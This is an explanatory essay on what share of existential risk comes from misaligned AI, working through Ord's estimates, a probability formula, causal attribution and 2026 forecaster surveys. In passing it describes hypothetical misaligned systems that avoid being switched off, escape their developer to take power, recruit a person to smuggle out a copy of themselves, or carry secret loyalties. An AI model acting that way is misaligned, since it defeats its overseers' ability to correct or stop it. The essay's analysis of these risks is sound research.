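# Does misaligned AI account for most existential risk, and what changes if AI is aligned?

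## Existential risk, misaligned AI and what is being compared

Existential risk is the probability that humanity permanently loses its future within some stated period. Many people who study it believe that more than half of it comes from misaligned AI, meaning artificial intelligence that pursues goals its operators did not intend. That would make misaligned AI a bigger danger than nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and everything else combined. Because the claim is about a proportion, it depends on the other dangers as much as on AI. Someone can accept it while thinking that misaligned AI will probably not cause a disaster, as long as they think the other dangers combined are even less likely to cause one. It is also possible to reject the claim and still consider AI very dangerous, for example because a government could misuse AI that does what it is told.

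Misaligned AI's share of existential risk matters because people partly use it to decide where to give money and what to work on. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, reports grants for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Its biosecurity grants were $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. In 2024 and 2025, it therefore gave between five and six dollars to AI for every dollar to biosecurity. The difference is larger at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder of work on catastrophic risks. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 86% of its money went to AI in 2025 and 7% to biosecurity.

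80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on which problems to work on in their careers, has ranked risks from AI at the top of its list since 2016. Its *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added a separate entry near the top for AI-enabled power grabs, in which a small group uses AI to seize and keep power. It also merged nuclear weapons into the broader problem of war between great powers.

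The size of a risk doesn't settle where the next person or dollar should go, so 80,000 Hours also considers how neglected and how solvable a problem is. It admitted that it did not know how likely or severe power grabs were, but still thought they might deserve more new people than AI takeover does, because so few people work on them. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and only tens on each of many other risks. So even if misaligned AI does account for more than half of existential risk, there is still room to argue about priorities. But that claim is a large part of the case for the current split of people and money, and if it is wrong, the split needs another defence.

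### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Toby Ord provides the usual definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three forms: extinction; unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive but civilisation never returns; and unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

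Existential risk would be much easier to define if it meant only extinction, as it does in American law. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why researchers want a broader definition. Suppose a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never re-emerges. Or suppose a totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who ever live afterwards live badly. Humanity survives in both cases, but almost everything that makes extinction so bad has still happened. Greaves also notes that extinction will happen eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition has to specify *premature* extinction.

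A global catastrophe is not necessarily an existential one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, which is roughly 800 million of the eight billion people alive. A pandemic that killed a billion people in three years and then ended would meet that definition. But seven billion people would remain, along with their farms, libraries and power stations, and if they rebuilt, the catastrophe would not have been existential. The nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild is both a global and an existential catastrophe.

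Other definitions of a global catastrophe use much lower thresholds. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, discusses one that requires only 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918–1920 easily meets that threshold but falls short of the 10% one, since most estimates put its death toll between 1% and 5% of the world's population.

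If global catastrophes are defined by deaths, some existential catastrophes don't count as global ones. For example, a regime could take over the world with little bloodshed and rule it miserably forever. A forecast of mass death therefore misses some existential catastrophes, and it also includes many events that humanity would recover from.

Permanence is also impossible to observe. Greaves imagines an observer shortly after a totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. The observer would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but the dictatorship might still turn out to be short-lived. Similarly, Willis and colleagues note that people living through a collapse might not know whether recovery was possible. Any estimate of existential risk therefore combines a guess about whether the disaster happens with a guess about whether anybody ever recovers from it. For most dangers other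 than AI, the estimate depends heavily on the second guess.

### Aligned with whom?

The claim is about advanced AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, or more. Writers call this artificial general intelligence (AGI), transformative AI or superintelligence. The terms differ in how much ability they require, and the differences sometimes affect estimates of the risk.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped to shape the field of AI alignment, called a system aligned if it is "trying to do what you want it to do", and misaligned if it isn't. The stereotypical misaligned system aims for a world with a great many paperclips, while people want to flourish. These goals can conflict even if the system doesn't hate anyone. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets out the standard reasoning that a system can reach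 almost any final goal more easily if it avoids being switched off and gathers resources, so a very capable system with a harmless-sounding goal might push people aside in pursuit of it.

Christiano's definition of alignment covers what a system is trying to do, not how skilled or wise it is. An aligned system can still misread an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, and it may be doing its best to help a terrible person.

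Suppose a dictator acquires an advanced AI system that does exactly what he asks, and he has it read every message in the country, identify anyone who might organise against him, and run the police and the army. Past rulers needed thousands of officials and soldiers to carry out such orders, and some of them might refuse, leak or defect, but this system does not. It can also help him extend his rule abroad, and choose and train a successor so that the regime outlives him. If the regime becomes permanent and worldwide, it is an existential catastrophe of the dystopian kind, even though the AI was aligned with the dictator and pursued only the goals he gave it.

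Misuse means people deliberately using AI that obeys them to cause great harm. Better alignment doesn't remove this danger and may increase it, because AI that reliably follows orders is more useful to a tyrant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that an alignment method could in principle avoid this.

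Whether the dictator's case counts as misuse depends on the definition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent. In misuse a user instructs the system to cause the harm, while in misalignment the system itself knowingly causes it. These definitions make sense for a company protecting its own product, because stopping a malicious user takes different tools from stopping a misaligned model. But if the dictator's own laboratory built the system, the developer intended the harm, and the case fits neither definition. This is a serious gap when adding up existential risk, so it is better to count any deliberate harm through obedient AI as misuse, whoever built the system.

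80,000 Hours raises the possibility of AI systems with "secret loyalties", which also blur the line between misalignment and misuse. Such a system appears to serve the public while its makers have trained it to advance their own interests. It looks misaligned to an ordinary user, but it is working as its makers intended, and their intention makes it a case of misuse.

Loss of control is another term often used for misalignment. It means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The two usually occur together in the scenarios that worry researchers, and Shah and colleagues count unintended, active loss of control as a kind of misalignment. But either can occur without the other. A company might keep a misaligned system under strict access limits and monitoring, and so never lose control of it. Or competition might push firms and governments to hand over one decision after another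 to systems that each obey their own operator, until nobody could take the decisions back.

AI takeover is a narrower category, in which AI systems that do not share human values end up holding decisive power, whether or not people survive. A takeover is not existential by definition. Greaves points out that if other beings replaced humans as the dominant species, the result need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided those beings were intelligent and could have lives that went well. Most people who worry about takeover expect a worse outcome, but turning an estimate of takeover into an estimate of existential catastrophe still requires judging how likely a takeover is to be one.

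### Four groups of risk

With these terms, existential risks sort into four groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned AI | Catastrophes that AI systems cause by pursuing goals their operators did not intend | An AI system escapes its developer and takes power |
| Other harms that involve AI | Misuse, mistakes, and damage from competition among many people and systems | A dictator rules the world through obedient AI |
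| Dangers that need no AI | Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids, supervolcanoes | A nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild |
| Unknown dangers | Hazards that nobody has yet identified | None, by definition |

The group of other AI harms, which people most often forget, includes mistakes as well as misuse. A mistake happens when a system does damage without knowing it will. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid, doesn't know that a line needs maintenance, and overloads it. They think mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. They also describe structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, and which nobody could have prevented just by fixing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment.

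Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis describes a slower route to AI catastrophe than the usual picture of a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. It starts with harms that look merely social, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the erosion of trust in institutions. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken the systems that would normally absorb a shock, until a modest disturbance sets off failures that spread from one system to the next and end in irreversible collapse. Whether such a chain is likely to end in *permanent* collapse is open to doubt. If it did, most of the cause would be people misusing AI or deploying it carelessly, and only some of it, perhaps none, would be misaligned goals.

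Some catastrophes fit more than one group. A pandemic that terrorists engineer with an AI system's help could be classed under pandemics or misuse, and Willis and colleagues expect AI to amplify the existing risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. One workable rule is to ask whether the catastrophe would have happened without the AI. Under this rule, the engineered pandemic is misuse if the terrorists needed the system, and otherwise belongs with the dangers that need no AI. Some cases still involve both misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. The most important thing when adding up the risks is to count each catastrophe only once.

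Unknown dangers need their own group because leaving them out of the total makes every known danger, including misaligned AI, look like a larger share than it is. They differ from speculative dangers, which people have at least thought of. MichaelA's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* lists nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, and radical scientific experiments among Ord's "other" human-made risks. Ord gives unforeseen risks a separate entry.

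### What a figure for "AI risk" covers

Published estimates of "AI risk" often cover both of the AI groups. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about catastrophes that AI directly causes, which covers both a misaligned system and an AI weapon used by people. The range of risks can be much wider. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 domains of AI risk, only one of which is AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

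Some estimates cover fewer risks than readers assume. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano said his estimate covered only the case where people try to build an AI that does what they want and it turns out not even to be trying to do so. He said it left out "most of the things people normally worry about". Labels can also be misleadingly broad. Until 2025, 80,000 Hours called its top-ranked problem "risks from artificial intelligence", although the article under that heading dealt mainly with misaligned goals. Ord's well-known estimate for "unaligned artificial intelligence" is about one in ten over a century, but it is unclear which AI dangers this includes.

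So a survey in which AI accounts for two-thirds of all existential risk may not be evidence that misalignment accounts for half. That depends on how much of the AI risk respondents would attribute to misalignment, and they may not have been asked.

### Two questions

The claim runs together two questions that need different evidence.

One question is what share of existential risk comes from misaligned AI. This share is the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI divided by the probability of one from any cause. Both probabilities are judged from today's perspective, so they reflect uncertainty about whether advanced AI will arrive soon, whether it will be aligned, and who will control it. Misaligned AI accounts for most existential risk if the share exceeds one half.

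The other is about residual risk, meaning how likely an existential catastrophe would be, and what would cause it, if people built advanced AI and misalignment caused no catastrophe. This assumption removes the uncertainty about alignment and leaves the risks from dictators, engineered viruses, nuclear war and anything nobody has thought of.

Subtracting misalignment risk from today's total existential risk doesn't tell us how much would remain if AI were aligned, because aligned AI could change the other dangers too. It could shrink some of them, for example by helping people detect a new virus within days and develop a vaccine soon after. It could also enlarge others, since a government might no longer need its citizens' cooperation for anything. Today's estimates of these dangers mostly average over futures with and without aligned AI.

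The two answers are also useful to different people. Someone choosing between a career in alignment and one in biosecurity wants to know misalignment's share of the risk, along with how crowded and how tractable each field is. Someone who expects the alignment problem to be solved, or who wants to know how much safety a solution would bring, needs to know the risk that would remain. They can learn little about that from a high share, because even if misalignment makes up most of today's risk, the remaining chance of catastrophe could still be higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft or a power station.

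## How to calculate a cause's share of risk, and what conditioning does to it

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the probability of every existential risk he could identify. As *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* pointed out, this was by far the most comprehensive set of estimates available. Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause within a hundred years, and a 1 in 10 chance of one caused by unaligned AI. Dividing 10% by 16.7% gives AI 60% of the total risk. If the 10% includes AI risks other than misalignment, misalignment's share is lower. Aird (2020) collected other estimates in a public database.

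| Cause | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | As a percentage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
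| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

The causes other than AI add up to about 9%. Nearly all of that comes from engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and the "other" group, which includes dystopias and nanotechnology. Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and all natural hazards together add up to about 0.3%.

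With AI's 10% included, the risks add up to 19% rather than 16.7%, and AI's share is 53% rather than 60%. The sum is higher because adding probabilities gives the right total only if no two of the events can happen together. If the risks are instead independent, like separate coin tosses, humanity's chance of surviving the century is the product of its chances of surviving each risk: 90% for AI, times 96.7% for engineered pandemics, and so on down the table. That product is about 82%, so the total risk is 17.8%, or 1 in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's 1 in 6. AI's share is then 56%.

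Ord also had a reason to put the total a little lower. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes on the book, quotes him as expecting "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". A world that is careless with AI is probably careless with viruses too, so catastrophes tend to occur in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none. According to the notes, Ord also recommends checking what changes if the risks are assumed to be independent, fully correlated, or fully anti-correlated. If no two catastrophes ever occur together, AI's share is 53%. If they overlap as much as possible, every future with some other catastrophe also has an AI catastrophe, so the total is 10% and AI's share is 100%.

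That 100% is strange, since humanity can lose its future only once. We can also divide the total according to which catastrophe comes first. If the risks are independent and each is as likely to strike in one year as in any other, AI comes first in about 54% of the futures that end in catastrophe.

So AI keeps its majority in this table under any assumption about correlation, but small changes to the entries can remove it. Ord warns in the caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If we use the plain sum and change only the AI entry, AI's share is 27% when the entry is three times lower and 77% when it is three times higher. AI loses its majority if its entry drops from Ord's 10% to below 9%. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said of someone who puts the risk from AI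 at 2% that "my number is just not all that different, really". He thought both numbers would justify similar actions, and perhaps they would, but at 2% AI's share is 18%. In his published reply to the book, James Fodor put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, which would make its share less than 1%.

The other large entries affect AI's share nearly as much. Tripling the figure for engineered pandemics lowers the share to 39%, and doubling the one for unforeseen risks lowers it to 45%. Ord found it hard to say why the unforeseen entry shouldn't be higher, given how badly people a century ago would have predicted today's greatest risks. The small entries have little effect. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since the book and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but even tripling the nuclear entry would lower AI's share by only half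 a percentage point.

Ord's total also assumes that people will respond to these dangers. He told Wiblin and colleagues that if humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, the total would be about 1 in 3. He didn't say how the extra risk would divide between the causes, so AI's share could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the extra risk came from AI, to 80%, if all of it did.

### A formula for misalignment's share

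Ord's AI entry combines two judgements. He thought there was about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. Multiplying them gives 10%. His other entries don't separate futures that have advanced AI from futures that don't, but a formula can. Take a fixed period, such as a century, and four probabilities:

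- *b* is the chance that people build advanced AI.
- *m* is the chance that misalignment causes an existential catastrophe if they build it.
- *a* is the residual risk, meaning the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes if they build it and misalignment causes none.
- *n* is the chance of an existential catastrophe if they never build it.

The last of these includes catastrophes that strike before anybody has the chance to build advanced AI, such as a nuclear war next year that ended civilisation for good. So *n* is an average over worlds that peacefully decide to do without advanced AI and worlds where catastrophe strikes first, which makes it higher than the risk in the peaceful worlds alone.

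An existential catastrophe can come about in three ways. People build advanced AI and misalignment causes the catastrophe, which has probability *bm*. Or they build it, misalignment causes no catastrophe, and something else does, which has probability *b*(1 − *m*)*a*. Or they never build it and a catastrophe happens anyway, which has probability (1 − *b*)*n*. Adding these up gives:

Total risk = *b*[*m* + (1 − *m*)*a*] + (1 − *b*)*n*

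Misalignment's share = *bm* ÷ total risk

The formula works even if the risks aren't independent. It counts no future twice, because *a* applies only to futures in which misalignment causes no catastrophe.

The simplest case is that advanced AI is certain to arrive, so *b* = 1 and *n* drops out. Misalignment then accounts for most of the risk if *m* is greater than (1 − *m*)*a*, or equivalently:

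*a* < *m* ÷ (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 10%, misalignment accounts for most of the risk as long as the residual risk is below 11%. If *m* is 25%, the residual risk has to be below 33%. When *m* is small, the threshold is barely higher than *m*, so it is roughly enough to compare the two risks and see which is larger. If *m* is above 50%, misalignment accounts for most of the risk whatever the residual risk is.

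For a less certain case, imagine 1,000 possible futures, and let *b* be 80%, *m* 12% and *n* 10%. People build advanced AI in 800 of the futures, and misalignment causes a catastrophe in 96 of those. The outcome in the other 704 depends on the residual risk.

| Out of 1,000 futures | Residual risk of 6% | Residual risk of 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misalignment catastrophes | 96 | 96 |
| Other catastrophes, with advanced AI | 42 | 141 |
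| Catastrophes without advanced AI | 20 | 20 |
| All existential catastrophes | 158 | 257 |
| Misalignment's share | 61% | 37% |

Two people could hold these views and still agree about everything to do with alignment, including when advanced AI will arrive, how hard it is to align, and what a misaligned system would do. They disagree only about risks such as dictators and engineered viruses, but that is enough for one to accept the claim and the other to reject it. With these values for *b*, *m* and *n*, the dividing line is a residual risk of about 11%.

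Misalignment's share also depends on *b*, the chance that people build advanced AI. If *b* is 50% instead of 80%, the share in the 6% column falls from 61% to 44%, because AI can be misaligned in fewer futures and *n* applies in more. A later arrival date also lowers the share, since it makes advanced AI less likely within the period.

Ord's numbers show the same effect in reverse. With *b* at 50% and *m* at 20%, misalignment accounts for 10 of his 16.7 percentage points of risk, or 60%, leaving 6.7 for everything else. Suppose for simplicity that the other dangers are equally likely with and without advanced AI, so that *a* and *n* are both about 7.4%. Someone who accepts these values of *m*, *a* and *n* but is certain that advanced AI will arrive this century should put misalignment's share at 77%, without thinking alignment any harder than Ord does.

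### How much risk would disappear

If misalignment makes up 61% of existential risk, solving it would remove less than 61% of the total, because humanity would still have to survive the other risks.

In the 6% column, misalignment catastrophes are prevented in 96 futures, but about 6 of those futures then have another catastrophe. The total number of catastrophes falls from 158 to 68, a cut of 57%. In the 20% column, about 19 of the 96 have another catastrophe, so the total falls from 257 to 180, a cut of only 30%. In general, preventing misalignment catastrophes cuts total risk by misalignment's share multiplied by (1 − *a*).

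This can determine whether a cause accounts for a majority or a minority of the risk. If Ord's risks are independent, removing AI risk entirely lowers the total from 17.8% to 8.7%, a cut of 51%, whereas AI's share of the risk is between 53% and 60%, depending on how one calculates it.

Epidemiologists have argued for decades about a similar problem with the population attributable fraction. To calculate it, they subtract the disease risk of people without some exposure, such as smoking, from the risk of the whole population, then divide the result by the risk of the whole population. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) explains that people interpret this fraction both as the proportion of disease that the exposure causes and as the proportion that would disappear without it, though the two aren't equivalent. The second interpretation requires assuming that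 removing the exposure changes nothing else, and having some way to remove it. Levine thinks that calling a fraction of the risk preventable is meaningless without a specific intervention in mind.

The value of removing one existential risk also depends on how large the others are. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example with two catastrophes, which humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% × 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% × 80%). Most people don't find this obvious. In one of their experiments, 783 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million between three independent risks. They spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

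At Ord's estimates of risk, the effect is modest. Taking one percentage point off the risk from AI improves humanity's overall chances about 7% more than taking one point off the risk from engineered pandemics. The effect is much larger on the estimates of people who think doom is likely from several causes. If a 90% risk remained after AI was aligned, solving alignment would save only one in ten of the futures that misalignment would have ended.

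### Conditioning on aligned AI

Conditioning on an event means discarding every future in which it doesn't happen and recalculating the probabilities from the rest. If we condition on people building advanced AI without a misalignment catastrophe, 704 of the 1,000 futures are left. Misalignment's share of the risk in those futures is zero by definition, and the remaining risk is *a*.

Misalignment's share of the risk isn't quite zero if the condition is only that the *first* advanced AI systems are aligned, because somebody could still build a misaligned system ten years later that causes a catastrophe. Anyone who gives a figure for the risk "given aligned AI" should therefore say whether they mean the first systems or every system in the period.

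Conditioning changes the total risk as well as each cause's share. In the 20% column, today's total risk is 25.7%, of which misalignment contributes 9.6 percentage points. Given advanced AI and no misalignment catastrophe, the risk is 20%. This is higher than the 16.1% left by subtracting misalignment's contribution from today's total, because the condition also rules out the futures without advanced AI, which are safer on these assumptions.

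The total can even go up. Suppose somebody thinks there is only a 20% chance of advanced AI this century, with a 5% chance of a misalignment catastrophe if it comes. They put the risk without advanced AI at 5%. But they expect advanced AI to help tyrants, so they put the residual risk, if it arrives and misalignment causes no catastrophe, at 20%. Their total risk today is about 9%. If they learned that advanced AI had arrived and that misalignment would cause no catastrophe, their estimate would more than double, to 20%, because the arrival of AI would raise it by more than the good news about alignment would lower it.

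Another problem with treating *a* as the risk given aligned AI is that a future without a misalignment catastrophe need not include aligned AI. The system might be misaligned but locked down well enough that it never does much harm, or it might cause a disaster from which humanity recovers.

Suppose AI is aligned in three-quarters of these futures, where the remaining risk is 4%. In the other quarter, AI is misaligned but contained, and the remaining risk is 12% because people can't trust it to help them against other dangers. The average is 6%, so quoting that as the risk with aligned AI would overstate it by half. In other cases the average could understate the risk with aligned AI, since a tyrant would get more use out of an obedient system than out of one nobody dares to release.

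### Learning that AI is aligned and causing it to be

Knowing the exact risk in futures with aligned AI wouldn't be enough to work out how much safer we would be if we *made* AI aligned. Alignment is more likely to succeed where companies are careful and governments are competent, and such places are also better at preventing pandemics and wars. Learning that AI is aligned would therefore lower our estimate of the risk partly because it is evidence that the world is well run.

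*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* gives a medical example with the same structure. A lifelong heavy smoker dies of lung cancer at 54, and how much longer he would have lived otherwise depends on how he avoided that death. If he had never smoked, he might have gained many years, because his risk of heart disease and other cancers would also have been lower. If chemotherapy had cured him, those other risks would have stayed the same, and he might have gained much less. Similarly, a civilisation that aligns its AI because it is careful about everything probably faces less risk from other causes too, while one saved by a lucky technical discovery probably faces the same other risks as before.

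Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose there are 100 futures with advanced AI, and in each one AI is either aligned or causes a catastrophe. The world is run competently in half of them and carelessly in the other half. Competent worlds succeed at alignment 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, which makes 45 and 25 successes. After a success, the remaining risk is 2% in a competent world and 12% in a careless one.

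Someone who learns they live in one of the 70 futures where alignment succeeds should expect a remaining risk of about 5.6%, since most of those futures are competent. Now suppose a researcher discovers a method that makes alignment succeed in all 100 futures. The average remaining risk is then 7%. In the 30 futures where alignment would otherwise have failed, it is over 10%, because 25 of them are still careless about everything else.

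The 57% and 30% cuts in risk in the earlier example are probably too large. They are correct only if the futures that alignment rescues face the same remaining risk as those that never needed rescuing. If bad government makes both misalignment and other catastrophes more likely, the rescued futures face a higher remaining risk.

Statisticians write P(catastrophe | aligned) for the risk after learning that AI is aligned, and P(catastrophe | do(aligned)) for the risk after someone intervenes to align it. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* uses the "do" version to define the proportion of disease that an exposure causes.

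The notation still doesn't specify how somebody brings the change about. Levine notes that persuading people to eat less would have very different effects on death rates from giving them all liposuction, even if both got rid of the same amount of obesity. Aligned AI could also come about in several ways. One company might find a technique and keep it secret, which would give it an advantage over every rival and perhaps over its own government. It might instead publish the technique, so that everybody, including people who want to build weapons, could have obedient AI. Or governments might agree to slow down until researchers had solved the problem, and that agreement might also help prevent wars. We have no reason to expect the same residual risk from all these routes, even though each ends with aligned AI.

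### Catastrophes with more than one cause

The formula for misalignment's share assumes that each catastrophe has a single cause, but an existential catastrophe may have several. Actuaries make the same single-cause assumption about deaths when they calculate how much longer people would live if a disease disappeared. *Life expectancy improvement for multiple cure distributions* explicitly assumes that exactly one cause is responsible for each death.

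Two unrelated disasters striking together is a minor concern. Ord pointed out to Wiblin and colleagues that if two independent events each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Overlap matters when one danger works through another, as it would if a misaligned AI system designed and released a virus.

Suppose that 16 out of 100 futures end in existential catastrophe. Misaligned AI causes 10 of these catastrophes, three of them by using an engineered virus. People release an engineered virus in another three, and something else causes the last three. Misaligned AI then has a part in 10 of the 16 (63%), engineered viruses in 6 (38%), and other causes in 3 (19%). The shares add up to 19/16, or 119%, because three catastrophes count toward both AI and viruses. This is normal when causes act together. As Levine explains, a heart attack that doctors attribute to high blood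 pressure is often attributable to high cholesterol too, since removing either could have prevented it.

To make the shares add up to 100%, we have to decide whether to count the three AI-designed pandemics under misalignment or under pandemics. If we count them under misalignment, its share is 10 out of 16, or 63%. If we count them under pandemics, misalignment's share falls to 7 out of 16, or 44%, even though the forecast of what will happen is the same.

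The three catastrophes count as misalignment if the test is whether they would have happened without the AI, and there is a good argument for classifying them that way. If better biosecurity had blocked the virus, the AI would still have had a reason to get people out of its way, and might have found another weapon. Preventing misalignment therefore prevents all three catastrophes, while preventing pandemics may prevent only some of them. The argument is weaker if the AI had no other way to win, because good biosecurity would then have been enough.

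Another option is to report the overlap separately. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* describes a method that gives each combination of causes its own share, so that the shares add up to 100%. In the example, misalignment without a virus accounts for 44% of the risk, misalignment with a virus for 19%, viruses without misalignment for 19%, and everything else for 19% (these sum to 101% because of rounding). Whether misalignment accounts for a majority therefore depends on how the overlap is assigned.

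Levine agrees with an older argument by Oscar Kempthorne that dividing an outcome among several causes is meaningless when they act together to produce it. She also shows how easily a broad definition can inflate a share. Being over 15 years old is a "risk factor" that accounts for essentially all breast cancer, but it explains nothing about the disease. Counting every catastrophe in which a computer played some part could likewise give AI nearly 100% of existential risk. But Kempthorne's objection has little force against catastrophes that have one dominant cause. If misaligned AI would still account for most existential risk after every disputed case was assigned to other causes, dividing the overlap differently wouldn't change that majority.

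The overlap is harder to confine when a cause acts indirectly. Ord uses "risk factor" for anything that makes existential catastrophes more likely, whether or not it is one itself. He estimates that eliminating the chance of great power war would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, mostly because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. That is 17 times the existential risk he assigns to nuclear war. Part of the reduction would presumably be in AI risk, since countries that don't fear each other have less reason to rush an unsafe system into use. As Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, the contributions of risk factors "don't have to add to one". Adding great power war as a row in his table would count some catastrophes twice and make AI's share look smaller than it is.

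## What forecasters say about AI's share, and how far to trust them

Ord's table is one person's judgement. Since he published it, several groups of forecasters have also compared AI with other dangers. Their estimates of AI's share of the risk this century range from a quarter to more than nine-tenths, depending on who answered, how many people had to die for an event to count, and how fast the forecasters expected AI to improve.

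All these figures cover every kind of harm from AI, so misalignment's share of the same catastrophes must be equal or lower. They also count deaths, whether or not humanity would recover.

### The expert panel of 2026

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. In May and June 2026 the Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. It asked them how likely a global catastrophe was from any cause and, separately, how likely AI was to directly cause one. A catastrophe was defined in the usual way, as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

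The forecasters answered for two different worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI catastrophe:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
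| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid through 2030. The Institute then divided each respondent's figure for AI catastrophe by their figure for all causes. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

The other dangers seem to be about the same size in both worlds. If 2% is 30% of the total in the slow world, the total is a little under 7%, which leaves about 5% for the other dangers. In the rapid world, subtracting 10% from 15% also leaves 5%. This arithmetic is rough, because medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other, but it gives no sign that experts expect rapid AI progress to make the other dangers much smaller or larger.

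Part of the disagreement within the panel is about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Forecasters who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same pandemic, caused by terrorists using an AI system, but disagree about whether to count it towards AI's share. The word "directly" in the question should have excluded some of these cases, but the rationales suggest that forecasters didn't always exclude them.

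Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill as many as 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting. When the Institute asked about smaller accidents, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters who are less worried about AI catastrophes evidently still don't think AI is harmless.

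### A quarter on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anybody can make forecasts and build a track record. Its *Ragnarök Question Series* asks what would be to blame if a global catastrophe occurred, with the same 10% threshold. By June 2026, 468 people had answered the question about AI, and the community forecast was 25%.

The question counts any catastrophe that results principally from "the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", according to the detailed terms quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a 2025 review of such forecasts. That would seem to include a catastrophe caused by an army deliberately deploying AI weapons, even though the question refers to an AI "failure-mode", which sounds like misalignment.

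In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked Metaculus users for the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, and in August 2025 the community forecast was 35%. A quarter of that is about 9%, close to the 10% that LEAP's median expert gives for an AI catastrophe if progress is rapid. The two groups nearly agree about the risk from AI, but Metaculus users put the risk from everything else at about 26%, compared with the panel's 5%. AI's share of the total is therefore 25% on Metaculus and 67% on the panel.

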